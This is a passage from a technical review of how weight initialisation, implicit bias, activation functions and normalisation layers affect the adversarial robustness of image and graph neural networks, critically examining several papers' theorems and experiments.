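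The idea that lazily trained networks inherit sensitivity from their initial function is more convincing when data is limited, because training then cancels that function only as far as the examples constrain it. In the extreme case, the examples don't constrain weights at all in directions that the data never occupy. But Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for the idea.

### Very small starting weights

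Zhu and colleagues also studied starting weights small enough to rule out lazy training. Their Theorem 2 concerns a ReLU network with $L$ layers, width $m$, one output, and starting weights with standard deviation $\beta_\ell$ in layer $\ell$. A fixed number $\alpha$ divides the output. Suppose that the width is much larger than the number of inputs, that training fits the data, and that

$$\alpha\gg\Big(m^{3/2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\beta_\ell\Big)^{L}.$$

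Then, with high probability, the weights of every layer at some point move by many times their original size.

The condition is met, for example, when $\alpha=1$ and the weights in every layer have a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, provided $m$ is much larger than $L^2$. At width 1,000, this standard deviation is $10^{-6}$, compared with 0.045 under He initialisation. A two-layer network then starts with scores of about $2\times10^{-11}$ for an input of length one, and its weights have to grow enormously before the scores reach the size of the labels.

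The assumption that training fits the data is a strong one for deep networks. At these settings, each hidden layer of a plain ReLU network shrinks a typical signal about 45,000-fold, so the gradients vanish long before they reach the first layer. Skip connections can carry the signal past the small weights. Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network that reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when started from the small weights, compared with 92.9 per cent from He initialisation.

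Theorem 3 bounds average sensitivity in a two-layer network early in training. With $n$ training examples, a width much larger than $n^2$ and a starting standard deviation of order $m^{-c}$, where $c\ge1.5$, it gives

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac{1}{m^{c-0.5}}\right).$$

The bound decreases as the network becomes wider, and it decreases faster for smaller starting weights. For $c=2$, the paper gives a rate of $m^{-2.5}$, but that rate comes from only the second term in the brackets. The first term is larger when $m$ is much larger than $n^2$, so the bound decreases as $m^{-1.5}$.

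The more serious problem is again that the scores are too small. The proof bounds the input gradient by the sum, over the hidden units, of each unit's absolute output weight times the length of its first-layer weight vector. For inputs of length one, the same sum also bounds the score. With 10 examples, width 1,000, $c=2$ and the hidden constant set to one, the sum is about 0.00002. A network with scores that small has not yet fitted labels of size one, so Theorem 3 describes networks that are insensitive because they have learned almost nothing.

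In their MNIST tests, Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of $1/m^2$. After the same 50 epochs, these networks were much less sensitive than those with He initialisation, and their sensitivity decreased steadily with width instead of rising first.

As in the comparison of LeCun and He initialisation, the plots don't show the margins, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from output scale. Accuracy would not settle this, because the networks were trained with the cross-entropy loss, and a classifier can be accurate with very small scores. The trend with width has a similar problem, since wider networks started from smaller weights. At width 16,384 the initial weights had a standard deviation of $3.7\times10^{-9}$, so they had to grow the most in the same 50 epochs.

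Some of the gap is probably real. Small starting weights leave little random sensitivity in directions that training does not affect, and in experiments by Melamed and colleagues this increased the adversarial distance. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* also reports a large effect on robust accuracy. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, four initialisation schemes gave similar accuracy on clean images, but at an attack size of 0.1 the best and worst differed in accuracy by about 60 per cent. The schemes differ in more than scale, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of lazy training.

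### Why feature learning does not guarantee robustness

Even if lazy training is bad for robustness, feature learning may not be much better. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic or exponential loss. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles down. Earlier work by other researchers showed that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

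$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{for every example } i.$$

Gradient descent thus tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least one on the correct side. This is an implicit bias, meaning a tendency towards certain solutions that is not written into the loss.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far from the data as possible, but this isn't always true in a ReLU network. Vardi and colleagues give an example with $d$ training points, half in each class. Each point has length $\sqrt d$ and is at right angles to all the others. Both networks below have one hidden unit per point and give every point a score of exactly $\pm1$.

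In the first network, each unit has the weight vector $2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. The bias keeps the unit's pre-activation well below zero at every point except $x_j$. A small change to a point can therefore affect only one unit, and bringing the score to zero takes a change of length $\sqrt d/2$.

In the second network, each unit has the weight vector $x_j/d$ and no bias. These weights are smaller, so the implicit bias favours them. But the input to every other unit is exactly zero, which is where the ReLU switches on. An attacker can therefore slightly activate all the units of the opposite class at once, and a change of length $2\sqrt2$ turns a score of 1 into $-1$. That length is about 2.8, compared with 14 for the first network with 784 inputs.

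The theorem extends this to any two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions, regardless of its width or starting weights. If the $n$ training points are nearly orthogonal to each other and each class contains a fixed share of them, moving any training point a distance of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ can flip its predicted class. The same direction works, up to sign, for all the training points and for every network that training might reach. There also exists a network that resists changes of order $\sqrt d$.

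For random points in 784 dimensions, the theorem covers datasets of only four or five examples. In experiments with input dimension $d$ up to 1,000 and as many as $d^{1.5}$ random points, a single small perturbation still flipped the network's predictions on nearly all of the points, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Vardi and colleagues also trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far beyond normal practice. The starting weights may have more influence when training stops earlier.

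Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the first two limitations. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other, and all the points in a cluster share a label. The training set can be much larger than the input dimension. Under the same implicit bias, the network classifies new points correctly with high probability, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its classification of almost all of them. Again, a more robust network exists, and flipping its classifications takes changes of more than $\sqrt d/8$. If the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is more robust than the trained network.

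Frei and colleagues stress that their result holds for feature learning, so escaping lazy training is not enough to make a network robust. But their attack can be much larger than the one on lazily trained networks. As a share of the input's length, the attack on lazily trained networks is of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, while theirs is of order $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. With 784 inputs and 10 clusters, these are 3.6 and 32 per cent, if the hidden constants are one. Feature learning could therefore improve robustness considerably and still fall short of what is possible.

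### How the activation function changes the outcome

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied which features a network learns from nearly the same kind of data. They scale the $K$ cluster centres to length one. They argue that an ordinary ReLU network with very small starting weights learns only two directions, the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones. These are enough to classify new points, but a change of about $1/\sqrt K$ to a point flips its predicted class. A network that learns each centre separately withstands changes of up to about $\sqrt2/2$ (0.71). This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could do better for every cluster.

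Min and Vidal changed the activation function to make a network learn the separate centres. For an input of length one, they multiplied the ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary ReLU.

The change matters most early in training, when the weights are still tiny and the units mainly rotate and hardly grow. Each unit with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the training points that activate it, with the opposite class counted negatively. With $p=1$, these points all count equally, so the unit turns towards the class average. With $p=3$, the points closest in angle count most, and the unit tends to settle on a single centre.

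Min and Vidal proved the robustness of the two classifiers, but only conjectured that training leads to them. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis of the rotation phase and with experiments on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The networks with $p=1$ learned the two averages, while those with $p=3$ learned all 10 centres and were much more robust to PGD. The scale of initialisation cannot explain the difference, because all the networks started from weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$.

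The advantage also appeared on real images with ordinary starting weights. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units and He initialisation to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Robust accuracy increased with $p$, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary ReLU. The hidden units did not correspond to individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. However, the internal representations of the training images were more varied than in the ReLU network.

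## Initialisation experiments on graph networks and small image classifiers

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, by Sofiane Ennadir, Johannes Lutzeyer, Michalis Vazirgiannis and El Houcine Bergou, varies the starting weights, whereas Min and Vidal kept them fixed and changed the activation function. It also attacks the networks after training, which Zhu and colleagues did not do with any of their networks, including the convolutional and residual ones. It is therefore a more direct test of whether initialisation affects robustness. Most of the experiments use networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

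### Graph networks and how to attack them

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a common test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,208 citations. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and the network has to sort the papers into seven subjects. CiteSeer is a similar dataset with 3,327 papers, 4,552 edges, 3,703 features and six subjects.

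A graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

$$H_\ell=\phi\big(\hat A\,H_{\ell-1}W_\ell\big),$$

where each row of $H_\ell$ describes one node. The matrix $\hat A$ lists the edges, scaled by how many neighbours each node has, so multiplying by it roughly averages the features of a node's neighbours. The weight matrix $W_\ell$ and the nonlinearity $\phi$ then work as in an ordinary network.

An attacker can change node features or add and delete edges. Changed features enter the network only at the input, whereas a changed edge alters $\hat A$ and so affects every layer. Ennadir and colleagues allowed a number of edge changes equal to 10 to 40 per cent of the graph's edge count, or 521 to 2,083 changes for Cora. The largest budget is enough to change a citation for every paper in Cora, so these attacks are much less subtle than the usual attacks on images.

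### A bound that doubles at every step

Ennadir and colleagues also derived a bound for general networks. Suppose a network has $T$ layers and a nonlinearity that never increases distances, such as ReLU or tanh. If an attacker can change the input by up to $\varepsilon$, Theorem 6 limits the average worst-case change in the output to

$$\gamma=\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^{t}\,\lVert W_0^{(i)}\rVert+2^{t+1}\,\lVert W_*^{(i)}\rVert\Big).$$

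Here $W_0^{(i)}$ is the starting weight matrix of layer $i$, $W_*^{(i)}$ is the matrix that training converges to, and $t$ is the number of epochs. Unlike average sensitivity, this measure concerns the worst perturbation, but both leave out the margin.

The proof starts from the product of the layers' spectral norms, so it only has to limit how large each matrix can become during training. It assumes that the loss is $L$-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. The gradient is zero at $W_*$, so at $W_t$ its length is at most $L\lVert W_t-W_*\rVert$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

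$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert\le(1+\eta L)\lVert W_t\rVert+\eta L\lVert W_*\rVert.$$

The proof allows any learning rate up to $1/L$. At that limit $1+\eta L$ equals two, so the first term can double at every step, which produces the $2^t$. These are gradient steps, which equal epochs only if each step uses the whole dataset. The proof also treats each layer as if it trained alone, but in a real network, a layer that has reached its final value can still have a large gradient while the other layers are moving.

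With a smaller learning rate, $(1+\eta L)^t$ replaces $2^t$. Ennadir and colleagues approximate this by $1+t\eta L$, which grows only linearly with training time. But the approximation is accurate only when $t\eta L$ is well below one, and at that point the network has hardly trained. By the same smoothness inequality, a network with $t\eta L=0.1$ has moved at most a tenth of the distance to its final weights.

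If the loss is also $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, each layer contributes $(1-\mu/L)^t\lVert W_0\rVert+2\lVert W_*\rVert$ to the bound, and the influence of the starting weights fades with training. However, a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so every initialisation would eventually lead to the same network. Networks with hidden layers don't have such a loss, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the loss.

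The next table lists these bounds for $\varepsilon=1$ and a two-layer network whose starting and final matrices all have norm one. The values in the second and third rows are exact sums of the recursion.

| Assumption | After 100 epochs | After 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 6 | $1.4\times10^{61}$ | $3.7\times10^{181}$ |
| $\eta L=0.1$ | $7.6\times10^{8}$ | $2.7\times10^{25}$ |
| $\eta L=0.01$ | 19 | 1,490 |
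| strongly convex, $\mu/L=0.01$ | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Once this network has converged, the product of its final norms limits the change in the output to 1. The bound in Theorem 6 therefore cannot be used to predict how robust a particular network is. The bound also keeps growing after the weights have stopped changing, so its growth is not evidence that longer training causes vulnerability.

In this example, doubling the starting norms raises the bound by 78 per cent after any number of epochs. This suggests at most that smaller starting weights are safer. Even that is uncertain, because the final weights depend on the starting weights and the formula treats the two as separate.

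The bounds for graph networks contain the same product, with extra factors for the graph. For attacks on edges, the square of the product also appears, and Ennadir and colleagues conclude that initialisation matters more for these attacks. Their bound for graph isomorphism networks, which add up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, stays above zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero, although an attacker who changes nothing can't affect the output.

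### Larger starting weights in graph networks

Ennadir and colleagues trained GCNs with two graph layers and 16 hidden features for 300 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated each experiment 10 times and reported averages without error bars. The two main attacks, a version of PGD for graphs and Mettack, both use gradients to choose which edges to change. Mettack also takes into account how the network would train on the altered graph. The bounds don't cover this case because they hold the trained weights fixed.

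The experiments varied the standard deviation $\sigma$ of Gaussian starting weights, the range of uniform weights, and a factor multiplying orthogonal weights. In all three cases, larger starting weights made the attacks remove more accuracy on both datasets. For Gaussian weights, the choice of $\sigma$ changed this loss by 5 to 15 percentage points at some of the larger attack budgets. Random edge changes removed fewer than 8 points on Cora at every $\sigma$, while Mettack removed more than 40 in the worst case.

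However, the Gaussian weights were unusually large. He initialisation would give Cora's first layer a standard deviation of 0.037. The experiment used values of $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.9, which are about 3 to 24 times as large if they applied to that layer directly. The results are evidence against oversized starting weights, but they are little help in choosing between LeCun and He initialisation.

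The orthogonal weights are more relevant, because a factor of 1 gives the first layer the same scale as LeCun's rule, and a factor of 1.4 gives it the same scale as He's. The plots cover factors from 1 to 4, so most of that range is also above the usual scale. For all three kinds of weights, the plots show only the accuracy lost to the attack, not whether larger weights also reduced clean accuracy.

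Initial weights that persist through training could explain the trend. In a two-layer GCN, the loss gradient reaches a first-layer weight only if the corresponding word occurs in a labelled paper or in a paper within two citations of one. An attacker can add an edge between a paper and another containing words that occur in none of these papers, and the random initial weights for those words then affect the prediction. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it would account for why the initialisation scale still matters after 300 epochs.

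### Accuracy under attack during training

Ennadir and colleagues also measured clean and attacked accuracy after every epoch. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while attacked accuracy peaked and then declined. The gap between the two reached more than 30 points on Cora and more than 20 on CiteSeer. The researchers recommend stopping training when attacked accuracy peaks, because clean accuracy is already close to its final value by then.

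The late decline reflects a loss of robustness, since clean accuracy did not fall with it. It doesn't confirm the bound, because the bound increases from the first epoch, whereas attacked accuracy improved at first. Leftover starting weights can't explain the decline either, because they don't grow during training. The networks must have learned something that made them more vulnerable, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did late in training.

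After 300 epochs, a network that trains faster may be further past its peak and so look less robust, even though stopping it earlier would remove the difference. Comparing initialisations at equal training loss would avoid this problem.

### The 60-point gap on MNIST

Ennadir and colleagues compared orthogonal, uniform, He and Xavier initialisations and found the largest difference in fully connected MNIST networks, where accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.1 differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst. True robust accuracy does not depend on the scale of the scores, so this result avoids a weakness in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

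The scale can still change the accuracy that an attack measures, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $p_i$ its predicted probability and $y$ the correct class. If the scores are large, $p_y$ is close to one and the other probabilities are close to zero, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Computer arithmetic can then round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

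This failure makes networks with large scores look more robust than they are. Larger starting weights tend to produce larger scores, so in the graph experiments this failure would have hidden the trend that Ennadir and colleagues found. Other failures could exaggerate the trend. For example, an attack that takes steps proportional to the gradient may move too little in a network with small scores, which would make small starting weights look safer than they are.

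The step size is another concern on MNIST. Ennadir and colleagues used 100 steps of size 0.1 for every initialisation, so at an attack size of 0.1 a single step can reach the maximum change allowed. If the attack follows the sign of the gradient and starts from the original image, each pixel can only keep its original value or move to one end of its allowed range, however many steps the attack takes. When Croce and Hein compared fixed steps of a tenth, a quarter and twice the attack size, a quarter was most often the most effective.

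AutoAttack, which Gupta and colleagues used in their study of width, comes from the same paper. Its versions of PGD adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss based on the ratio

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10 percentage points. A correction of that size would not remove a 60-point gap, but some of the defences failed completely, so the MNIST result needs a test of this kind.

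Graph networks have a similar problem. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reviews 49 papers on defences for graph networks and finds that almost none used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Adaptive attacks were far more successful than the usual ones, and an undefended GCN was more robust than some of the defended models. This matters most for Ennadir and colleagues' additional tests, which applied their standard attacks to two defended graph networks, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard. In those tests, initialisation made a clear difference on CiteSeer and a third dataset, ACM, but not much on Cora.

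Even if the MNIST gap is real, the size of the initial weights may not be its cause. Between layers of equal width, Xavier and orthogonal weights have the same variance, but orthogonal weights have a spectral norm of 1 instead of about 2. In a two-layer network whose final matrices have norm one, Theorem 6 gives a bound 2.6 times as large for Gaussian He weights as for orthogonal ones. The theorem does not relate that factor to a loss of accuracy.

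### Shallow networks hardly test trainability

The similar clean accuracy on MNIST counts against a strict trade-off. If one initialisation is much more robust than another and fits the task equally well, its robustness has little apparent drawback. Ennadir (2026) describes such gains as coming at "very limited costs" in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. But the comparison of the four initialisations doesn't include training speed.

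The trade-off Zhu and colleagues proposed also concerns deep networks, where the wrong initial weights can prevent training. Signals have little room to vanish or explode across only two graph layers. Even with LeCun initialisation, two ReLU layers reduce the mean squared signal only fourfold.

Deep graph networks would be a harder test. *Reducing Oversmoothing through Informed Weight Initialization in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that repeated averaging over neighbours makes the nodes' representations increasingly alike, until the nodes are indistinguishable to the network. *Breaking the Curse of Depth in Graph Convolutional Networks* identifies vanishing and exploding gradients under common initialisations as another cause of poor performance in deep GCNs.

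The usual rules for setting the starting weights also ignore the averaging over neighbours in a graph network. If a node has four neighbours with independent features of mean zero, averaging them reduces the mean square to a quarter before the weights are applied. He initialisation doesn't compensate for this, so the signal can shrink from layer to layer. Neighbouring papers in a citation network tend to have similar features, so averaging shrinks the signal less. The right weight scale therefore depends on the graph as well as on the number of inputs.

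## Batch normalisation: easier training and greater vulnerability

A deep network may fail to train if its starting weights are badly scaled, and the right scale depends on the architecture. Batch normalisation largely removes this problem by rescaling the signals inside the network as it runs. Networks that use it usually train faster, but several groups have found that they are also more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The trade-off between trainability and robustness may therefore extend beyond the choice of weight variance, although other ways of making training easier seem to reduce robustness less.

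### What batch normalisation does

Training usually processes images in batches of, say, 128. For each hidden unit, batch normalisation computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the unit's input over the batch. It then replaces the value $h_i$ for image $i$ with

$$\tilde h_i=\gamma\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta .$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights. During training, each layer keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. After training, it uses these averages, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

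If all of a unit's weights are ten times larger, $h_i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are ten times larger too, and the normalised value stays the same (apart from the effect of $c$). With the same random draw, LeCun and He initialisation therefore give identical normalised layers. The scale still affects training speed. Weights ten times larger have gradients ten times smaller, so one step at the same learning rate changes them by a hundredth as much relative to their size.

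### Gradients that grow with depth

Gradients can grow rapidly from layer to layer at initialisation, even with batch normalisation. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) analysed very wide, fully connected networks without skip connections. With ReLU and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi-1)$, about 1.47, at each layer. Over 50 layers, the gradient becomes about 14,000 times longer. Changing the variance of the starting weights cannot prevent this, because normalisation cancels the change in scale.

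The factor of 1.47 comes from combining ReLU with normalisation. After normalisation, a unit's values across the batch have mean zero and variance one. The ReLU halves the mean square of a small change to the signal. It reduces the variance across the batch by more, to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.34$, because its outputs have a positive mean, which doesn't count towards the variance. The next normalisation scales the variance back to one and scales the mean square of the change by the same factor. The mean square of the change therefore grows by a factor of $0.5/0.34\approx1.47$.

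This growth is more than a matter of scale, unlike the gap between LeCun and He initialisation. Batch normalisation keeps the spread between images constant, so a small change to one image grows relative to the differences between images. The same happens with two perpendicular inputs in the first layer of a plain He network, where the squared distance between them shrinks by a factor of 1.47 while a small change keeps its size on average. There the effect fades with depth because the inputs become more alike from layer to layer. At every layer, batch normalisation subtracts what the images have in common, so the growth continues at the full rate.

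A very deep normalised network without skip connections is therefore hard to train. In shallower networks the growth does little harm because, as Yang and colleagues found, a single training step makes the gradients much more even across layers. Activation functions closer to linear reduce the growth. With no nonlinearity and a batch of $B$ images, the growth factor is $(B-2)/(B-3)$, or 1.008 for a batch of 128.

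### Lower robustness after training

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalisation and tested them on noisy and attacked images. Most of the networks were VGGs, which are convolutional networks without skip connections. The table shows some of their accuracy results in per cent. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

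| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Random noise | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | no | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 |
| | yes | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | no | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 |
| | yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | one layer only | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 |
| | yes | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | no | 90.4 | 60.7 | 32.8 |
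| | yes | 91.5 | 65.4 | 22.0 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | no | 98.0 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| | one layer only | 97.9 | 76.6 | 22.9 |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in every pair. Its effect on clean accuracy was small and usually positive. The results for random noise were less consistent on ImageNet, where normalised networks sometimes did better.

Batch normalisation also made training easier. In a separate test with fully connected networks on MNIST, Galloway and colleagues trained the normalised networks for 10 epochs and the others for 40, because the latter took longer to converge. On CIFAR-10, the deepest VGG network they could train from He initialisation without normalisation had 13 layers, and even that failed for one of ten random seeds. With batch normalisation, they could train networks with 16 and 19 layers. Under attack, these deeper networks were 29 to 30 per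 cent accurate, compared with 56 per cent for an unnormalised network with 8 layers.

Batch normalisation comes closer to a real trade-off than anything in the comparison of LeCun and He initialisation. It made otherwise untrainable networks trainable, but attacks on trained networks showed a loss of robustness. The additional depth was of little use here, however, since the 16- and 19-layer networks had slightly lower clean accuracy than the normalised 13-layer network.

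Exploding gradients can't fully explain the vulnerability. The MNIST network in the table had only one normalised layer, so its gradients didn't grow from layer to layer, yet its accuracy under attack fell by 44 percentage points.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grows with the number of pixels. Galloway and colleagues argue that batch normalisation confounded those experiments, and that vulnerability has no inherent link to image size. In their own tests, enlarging MNIST images from 28 to 84 pixels per side reduced accuracy under attack from 22.9 to 6.1 per cent with batch normalisation, but also from 66.7 to 47.6 per cent without it. Strong weight decay made more difference. When it was used without normalisation, accuracy under attack was 87.9 per cent at both 56 and 84 pixels per side, though clean accuracy fell by about one point at the larger size.

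### Other kinds of normalisation

*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports that other normalisation layers have a similar effect. These other layers compute the mean and variance from each image alone. Layer normalisation computes them over all the units of a layer, group normalisation over groups of channels, and instance normalisation over each channel separately. The next table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under a PGD attack of Euclidean size 0.25.

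| Dataset and network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.8 / 62.2 | 96.4 / 52.9 | 96.6 / 47.4 | 96.2 / 59.6 | 96.2 / 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 90.7 / 13.4 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 68.0 / 13.7 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

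Layer normalisation made the ResNet-50 networks less accurate on clean images as well as less robust, so the loss of robustness is not simply a trade-off for higher accuracy.

The size of the drop in robustness is less certain. PGD with the cross-entropy loss can fail on networks with large scores, so Benz and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses differences between scores. The two attacks gave similar results for most networks. But for the unnormalised ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 29.2 per cent under PGD to 17.1 per cent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while the batch-normalised network stayed at about 9 per cent. This reduced the gap between the two networks from 20 percentage points to 8.

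Galloway and colleagues also checked for misleading gradients by creating adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and testing them on another. Examples from normalised networks did less damage to unnormalised networks than examples from unnormalised networks did to normalised ones. They took this as confirmation that unnormalised networks are more robust, but Benz and colleagues offer a different reason for such an asymmetry. They found that adversarial examples created on unnormalised networks transfer better in general. In a simple iterative attack on ImageNet, examples created on a ResNet-50 had an average success rate across six networks of 90 per cent when the ResNet-50 had no batch normalisation and 74 per cent when it did. The transfer test therefore can't distinguish a robust target from a weak source of attacks.

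### Fragile features

Benz and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the features that normalised networks learn. A feature here is any function of the image that correlates with the label, and it is fragile rather than robust if an attacker can remove that correlation by changing the image slightly. Fragile features are useful on ordinary images, so a network that learns more of them may become more accurate but less robust.

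To test this idea, Benz and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on a dataset in which only fragile features predicted the label. Without batch normalisation, accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, no better than guessing, whereas the normalised network began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another dataset, the robust features of each image pointed to one class and the fragile features to another. The normalised network first followed the robust features, peaking at about 80 per cent agreement, and later switched mostly to the fragile ones. The unnormalised network followed the robust features throughout.

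These results may partly reflect a failure to optimise the unnormalised networks. The experiments changed only the normalisation, but unnormalised networks often need a smaller learning rate. A better-tuned network without normalisation might also have learned the fragile features.

Evidence about other ways to stabilise training matters more for the wider question of a trade-off. Benz and colleagues measured how similar the loss gradient at an image is to the gradient at a nearby noisy copy, since this similarity tends to be high in robust networks. Batch normalisation lowered it throughout training, so faster training alone does not explain the effect. Skip connections, which also stabilise training, had little effect on the similarity by the end of training.

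Fixup, a rule for setting the starting weights of residual networks that largely replaces normalisation, lowered the similarity less than batch normalisation did and gave about the same clean accuracy. The wide residual network with a single normalised layer in the first table also used Fixup, and it was 5.4 points more accurate than the fully normalised version under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 1.3 points less accurate on clean images. So a good initialisation can provide much of the benefit of batch normalisation with a smaller loss of robustness, which would be hard to explain if trainability itself caused the vulnerability.

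### A Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a normalised network's Lipschitz constant, which measures its worst-case sensitivity to input changes, can grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and the activations are linear. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so the growth must come from how normalisation interacts with the weights.

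The theorem treats a whole batch as the input. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit, and let the numbers of images and units both equal $k$. Each layer computes

$$X_\ell=\mathrm{BN}(X_{\ell-1}W_\ell),$$

where BN divides each column by its length. (The basic version leaves out the subtraction of the mean.) For any depth $m$, there are orthogonal weights for which the Lipschitz constant is at least $Ce^{\gamma m}$, with positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$ that do not depend on $m$.

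The proof compares two batches that start exponentially close together. One is rank-deficient, which means that some image in it is a weighted sum of the others, as when a batch contains the same image twice. Multiplying by a weight matrix and rescaling the columns can't increase the rank, so this batch stays rank-deficient at every layer. The other batch has full rank. With suitable weights, each layer moves its columns further apart until they are nearly perpendicular, and the batch is then at least a fixed distance from every rank-deficient batch, including the first one.

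Two images and two units are enough to see the amplification. Suppose that both columns of the first batch equal the same unit vector, while the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the second batch are unit vectors separated by a tiny angle $\varphi$. A weight matrix that rotates by 30 degrees turns them into

$$\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_1+\tfrac12x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_2-\tfrac12x_1 .$$

The first of these has a length of about 1.37 and the second about 0.37. In the second column, the parts that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have in common mostly cancel, while their small difference remains. Rescaling the column to length one magnifies that difference, and the angle between the columns doubles to $2\varphi$. The equal columns of the first batch stay equal. If every layer uses the same rotation, 20 layers increase the angle about a million-fold, provided it starts small enough. (At 45 degrees the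 second column would almost vanish, and a single layer could amplify the difference without limit. In practice, the constant $c$ prevents this.)

Soleymani and colleagues also show that this can change a prediction. They add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The rank-deficient batch then has a margin that does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small change still flips its class. This result avoids the main weakness of the bounds on average sensitivity, which is that they do not account for the margin.

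### How far the theorem applies

The theorem establishes that bad weights exist, and its proof selects them layer by layer, but it does not show that random initialisation or training produces them. The pair of inputs is also unusual. When Soleymani and colleagues simulated a network with weights chosen this way, the special pair separated exponentially, but random pairs of nearby inputs showed almost no growth in separation with depth, even at the 95th percentile.

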